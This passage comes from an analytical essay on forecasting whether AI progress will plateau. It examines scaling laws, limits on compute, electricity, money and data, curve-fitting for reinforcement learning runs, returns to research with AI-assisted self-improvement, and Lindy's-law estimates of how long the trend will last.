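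The rule also has a weakness, because it assumes that the forecaster comes across the trend at a random moment. People who called a plateau in 2024 and 2025 had just seen expensive models disappoint, and that was real information. But they wrongly applied it to the whole trend when another method was already taking over. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months before the reports about Orion appeared.

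Nobody has kept a complete list of plateau calls made in advance, so we can't calculate how often they are right. The cases suggest which calls deserve more trust. Hubbert and Gelsinger each had a physical quantity to measure, and each specified which method of producing oil or speeding up chips would reach its limit. The weaker calls mostly relied on a recent slowdown or a disappointing product. Even a good estimate of a limit can fail, as Hubbert's world forecast did, so a forecaster also needs to consider how the estimate could be wrong and who might find a way around the limit.

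## Judging a limit from what drives the curve

Hubbert's forecast of American oil production worked because he estimated how much oil there was, rather than inferring a limit from the production curve. To do the same for AI, a forecaster has to identify what goes into better models (compute, electricity, money, data and research) and ask how long each can keep growing.

### Diminishing returns without a slowdown

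In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the error of their language models fell roughly as

*C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the compute used for training. Halving the error therefore takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. That sounds like a wall, but compute has also grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Since 5^(−0.05) is about 0.92, fivefold growth cuts the error by about 8% every year.

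| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly fall in error | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7.7% | 9 |
| 3× | 5.3% | 13 |
| 2× | 3.4% | 20 |
| none | 0 | never |

Returns diminish from the start, because each further 8% reduction in error takes five times as much compute as the one before. But progress over time doesn't slow as long as compute keeps growing by the same factor. It slows when compute grows more slowly, and the error curve can't be used to predict when that will happen.

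The exponent of 0.05 is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the whole error, including the part that no model can remove. The MIT team that compared Transformers with LSTMs subtracted that part and measured an exponent of 0.093. With that exponent, halving the remaining error takes about 1,700 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, the remaining error falls by about 14% a year.

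The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern. Estimates used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that the index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The relationship looks close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. If methods stayed fixed, the index would rise 10 or 11 points a year with compute growing fivefold annually, and 4 or 5 points a year with compute doubling annually.

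### Compute, electricity and money

The largest AI companies have been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the rest because they started with a small share, which was still 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If that share is 20% and the same growth rates continue, the two companies will use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years.

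They may have less time than that. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also found signs of further slowing, but these weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the two companies keep growing fourfold, they will need every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2029.

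After that, frontier companies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Even allowing for cheaper computing, fourfold growth would then require that spending to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are paying for most of the construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their combined capital spending was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth at that pace would depend on lenders and investors.

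Much the same is true of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly tripling each year. Five more years of tripling would bring capacity to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the whole United States. More efficient chips can do more computation with the same power, but OpenAI's forecast already implies slower growth in capacity, of about 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027.

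Chip factories are another limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI chips used about 15% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before AI companies have to wait for new factories. The paper expects compute growth to slow by around 2029 because of limits on either investment or factories.

These limits don't imply a sudden stop. If the world had 20 million AI chips and bought another 10 million every year, the stock would grow by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third, even with flat spending and no improvement in the chips. Epoch AI says there is no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies can still train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years after growth in compute does.

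Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much slower growth in compute could delay gains in METR's time horizon. The horizon and the compute used for training both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The team assumes that investment in compute also leads to better methods, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the horizon doubles every seven months while compute quadruples each year, it will double every 14 months once compute only doubles each year. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, the team found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Their assumption excludes the possibility that AI systems will speed up research enough to offset slower growth in compute.

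### How much data is left

Data is harder to judge because companies publish little about it. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how much AI companies spend on data.

The stock of human text is easier to estimate. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected companies to use it all between 2026 and 2032. This estimate resembles Hubbert's for American oil and has the same weakness, because it covers only one source of data and one way of using it. A company that reuses text, generates its own or moves to reinforcement learning can keep improving its models after the new text runs out.

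Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, called environments, which are tasks with a way to score the answers. In May 2025, Redwood Research thought a shortage of useful environments was limiting this kind of training, though companies were quickly building more. If people have to build most environments by hand, the supply can grow only as fast as companies can hire and pay them. If models can write good ones, compute becomes the main limit again. Outsiders didn't know which was closer to the truth for models such as o3.

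### Forecasting the ceiling of one training method

A single training run is a much simpler process than the whole field, and researchers have successfully forecast where one will level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They kept another 1,000 problems for testing and gave the model 16 attempts at each of them after every 100 training steps. Then they fitted this curve to its success rate:

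*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used so far, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* describes how steeply the curve rises.

Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to data from the first 50,000 hours had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half of the run followed it closely. To see how much chance affected the result, they also repeated a smaller run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 percentage points either way, so the team adopted a margin of error of 2 points.

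The forecast used half of the large run's compute, but the curve had nearly finished rising by then, and S-curves are much easier to extrapolate at that stage. The fitted halfway point was about 10,900 GPU-hours. With the team's constants, the formula gives 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end.

Even then, the choice of curve mattered. The team also fitted a power law, the kind of formula researchers use for pre-training, to the same data, and it gave a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. They could reject the power law because they had continued the run and seen the later results.

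The right formula is harder to choose earlier in a run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. The levelling off usually appears only in a late stage that most researchers can't afford to reach. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute used for the fit, but predicted programming and planning scores less reliably.

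Khatri and colleagues also found that changing the method can raise the ceiling:

| Training method | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Early version | 52% |
| Early version with more precise arithmetic in the last layer | 61% |
| Final recipe | 61% |
| Final recipe with longer answers | 64.5% |
| Final recipe with more problems per training step | 64.5% |
| Final recipe with a larger model | 71% |

The final recipe combined existing methods, so these gains were incremental in that sense. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the early version could have been right about its 52% ceiling but wrong about what the same team would achieve by calculating the last layer more precisely. Some methods that led with little compute later fell behind. Others became unstable and got worse, so an S-curve would not have described them.

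The team could forecast the large run because the model, the training problems and the test all stayed the same. They had about 75 measurements from the part of the run they used, could repeat smaller runs, and could train past the bend to check whether they had chosen the right curve. The score also had a maximum of 100%. The history of AI, by contrast, happens only once, produces a few new frontier models a year, and includes changes of method that nobody planned at the start. Its ceiling would be that of the best method anyone will ever find, which no existing training run can measure.

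### Epoch AI's warning about reasoning models

In May 2025, Epoch AI used the growth of compute for reasoning training to forecast a possible slowdown in reasoning models. OpenAI had used ten times as much of this compute for o3 as for o1, and had released o3 four months after o1. That pace, equivalent to a thousandfold a year, could continue only while reasoning training used a small part of a company's compute. After that, it would have to slow to the general rate of compute growth, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought this might happen "perhaps within a year", and that progress in reasoning models might then slow as well.

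How long reinforcement learning compute can keep growing tenfold every three to five months depends on its starting point, which is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. At that rate, the gap of about 170-fold would close in seven to 11 months. Redwood Research guessed that o3 had already used far more than R1, about as much as GPT-4's pre-training, and that companies had room for perhaps another 30-fold increase. That would take about six months at the pace from o1 to o3.

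The first half of the forecast seems roughly right, but it is hard to check because most companies don't publish how much compute they use for each kind of training. Khatri and colleagues report that xAI also increased its reinforcement learning about tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. If the chart was accurate, xAI had reached that level within two months of the forecast.

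The slowdown in progress hasn't appeared on Epoch AI's own index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 14 points a year over the first interval and 15 over the second, which includes the end of Epoch AI's one-year period. METR's time horizons also kept lengthening.

So growth in this input probably slowed sharply without visibly affecting overall progress. One possible reason, which Epoch AI had mentioned, is that better data and methods, rather than more compute, caused most of the gains from reasoning training. Ordinary growth in total compute also continued, and the index measures all improvements together, so gains elsewhere could hide a slowdown in reasoning training. Epoch AI said only that progress "may" slow, which these scores don't refute. But anyone who took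 the end of the tenfold increases as the start of a plateau would have been wrong so far.

### Whether research is getting harder

Better methods also depend on how much research is done. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The smooth curve did not show this large fall in progress per researcher. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, the curve would have bent long before.

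Cunningham and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They assume that better methods make training three times as efficient each year, the figure Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training in 2024. Research effort, which includes staff and the compute used for experiments, has also grown about threefold a year. At that rate it grows 18-fold in less than three years.

They summarise this as a return to research of about 1, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually makes methods 1% more efficient. Suppose this is right and that each doubling of efficiency doubles the work needed for the next 1% gain. If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow immediately but never quite stop. Methods would become about 6.5 times as efficient over five years, compared with 243 times on the present trend.

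The small contest to train GPT-2 points the other way, since METR found that a 1% gain took about the same number of hours even as the record time halved. That estimate was rough, and the figures for the whole field aren't much better. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* warns that the debate about AI speeding up its own research rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

AI systems may now offset some of the rising difficulty by doing part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

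*r* · *u* · *s* > 1

where *r* is the return to research, *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *s* is how many points the index gains when efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). With *r* at 1 and *s* at 6.5, *u* has to be at least 15%. From what AI companies report about how much their engineers gain, they estimate that *u* has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

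At 9%, a 1% improvement in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. That increases research effort by about 0.6%, which eventually makes methods another 0.6% more efficient. The next round adds about 0.3%, and later rounds keep shrinking, so the total gain, including the original 1%, is about 2.4%. At 15%, each round would be about as large as the one before.

The calculation is very rough. In METR's survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold. Such answers are hard to interpret, since an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still spend much of the day waiting for experiments. The result also depends on the other inputs. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, as Ho guesses, *r* would rise to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if *s* is 6.5,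 a tenfold gain from methods and a fourfold gain from compute should together raise the index by about 24 points a year. It has risen by only about 15, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The authors think AI's effect on research has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, but they also describe how one could end. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. If they cut that part's compute by a factor of 100, the whole run still needs about half as much compute as before, because the other part hasn't changed. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other part. The first part may also have a limit, as chip efficiency does.

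Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), list other possible bottlenecks, including data and compute for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The shape of the curve may not reveal which situation we are in. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while it is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. A forecaster would have to measure the feedback itself, which would require companies to publish more about how they use AI in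 their research.

### A forecast for someone who knows nothing

For people who don't trust any of these estimates, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers the rule that a trend should last about as long again as it already has, which Alexander calls Lindy's law. Its formula assumes that we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted *T* years and is a fraction *f* of the way through, its total length is *T*/*f*, so it will last at least *t* more years if *f* is less than *T*/(*T* + *t*). The probability of this is also *T*/(*T* + *t*), because every value of *f* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

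If the trend in AI began in 2019, the rule gives it a median of seven more years from 2026 and a 22% chance of ending within two (1 − 7/9). The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance that the trend will last extremely long. Alexander's claim that it should continue "on average" for another seven years is therefore true only of the median.

The answer depends a lot on the start date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. He also mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, though OpenAI released it in 2018.

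| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 10 years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 42% | 2040 |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 8 years | 20% | 56% | 2034 |
| Usual start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 59% | 2033 |
| Acceleration on Epoch AI's index, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 83% | 2028 |

The last row is the hardest to dismiss. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found such a change in April 2024. Anyone who accepts that finding should count from then, which makes another change within two years as likely as not. The 22% is the chance of any change, including a further acceleration, so the chance of a plateau is lower unless every possible change is a slowdown.

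The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People don't choose at random when to study a trend, and most of those now asking about AI began after ChatGPT had made AI's progress obvious. If we apply the rule every year to an imaginary trend that lasts exactly ten years, the median forecast of its total length after two years is four years. After five years the forecast is ten, which is correct. After nine it is 18, and the rule gives only a 10% chance that the trend will end in the coming year, although it will. Over the trend's whole life, the forecasts are too short about as often as they are too long, but we can't use them to tell when the end is near.

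Under this rule, a trend also becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. That makes sense for a trend we know nothing about, but growth that uses up a limited supply gets closer to its end every year. OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI chips once they have most of them, no matter how long they have been doing so. We should therefore expect compute growth to slow around the end of the decade, even though its odds of continuing improve each year under the rule. Whether AI progress then slows too depends on how much progress can come from better methods and AI-assisted research without that growth, and estimates of both are still very uncertain.
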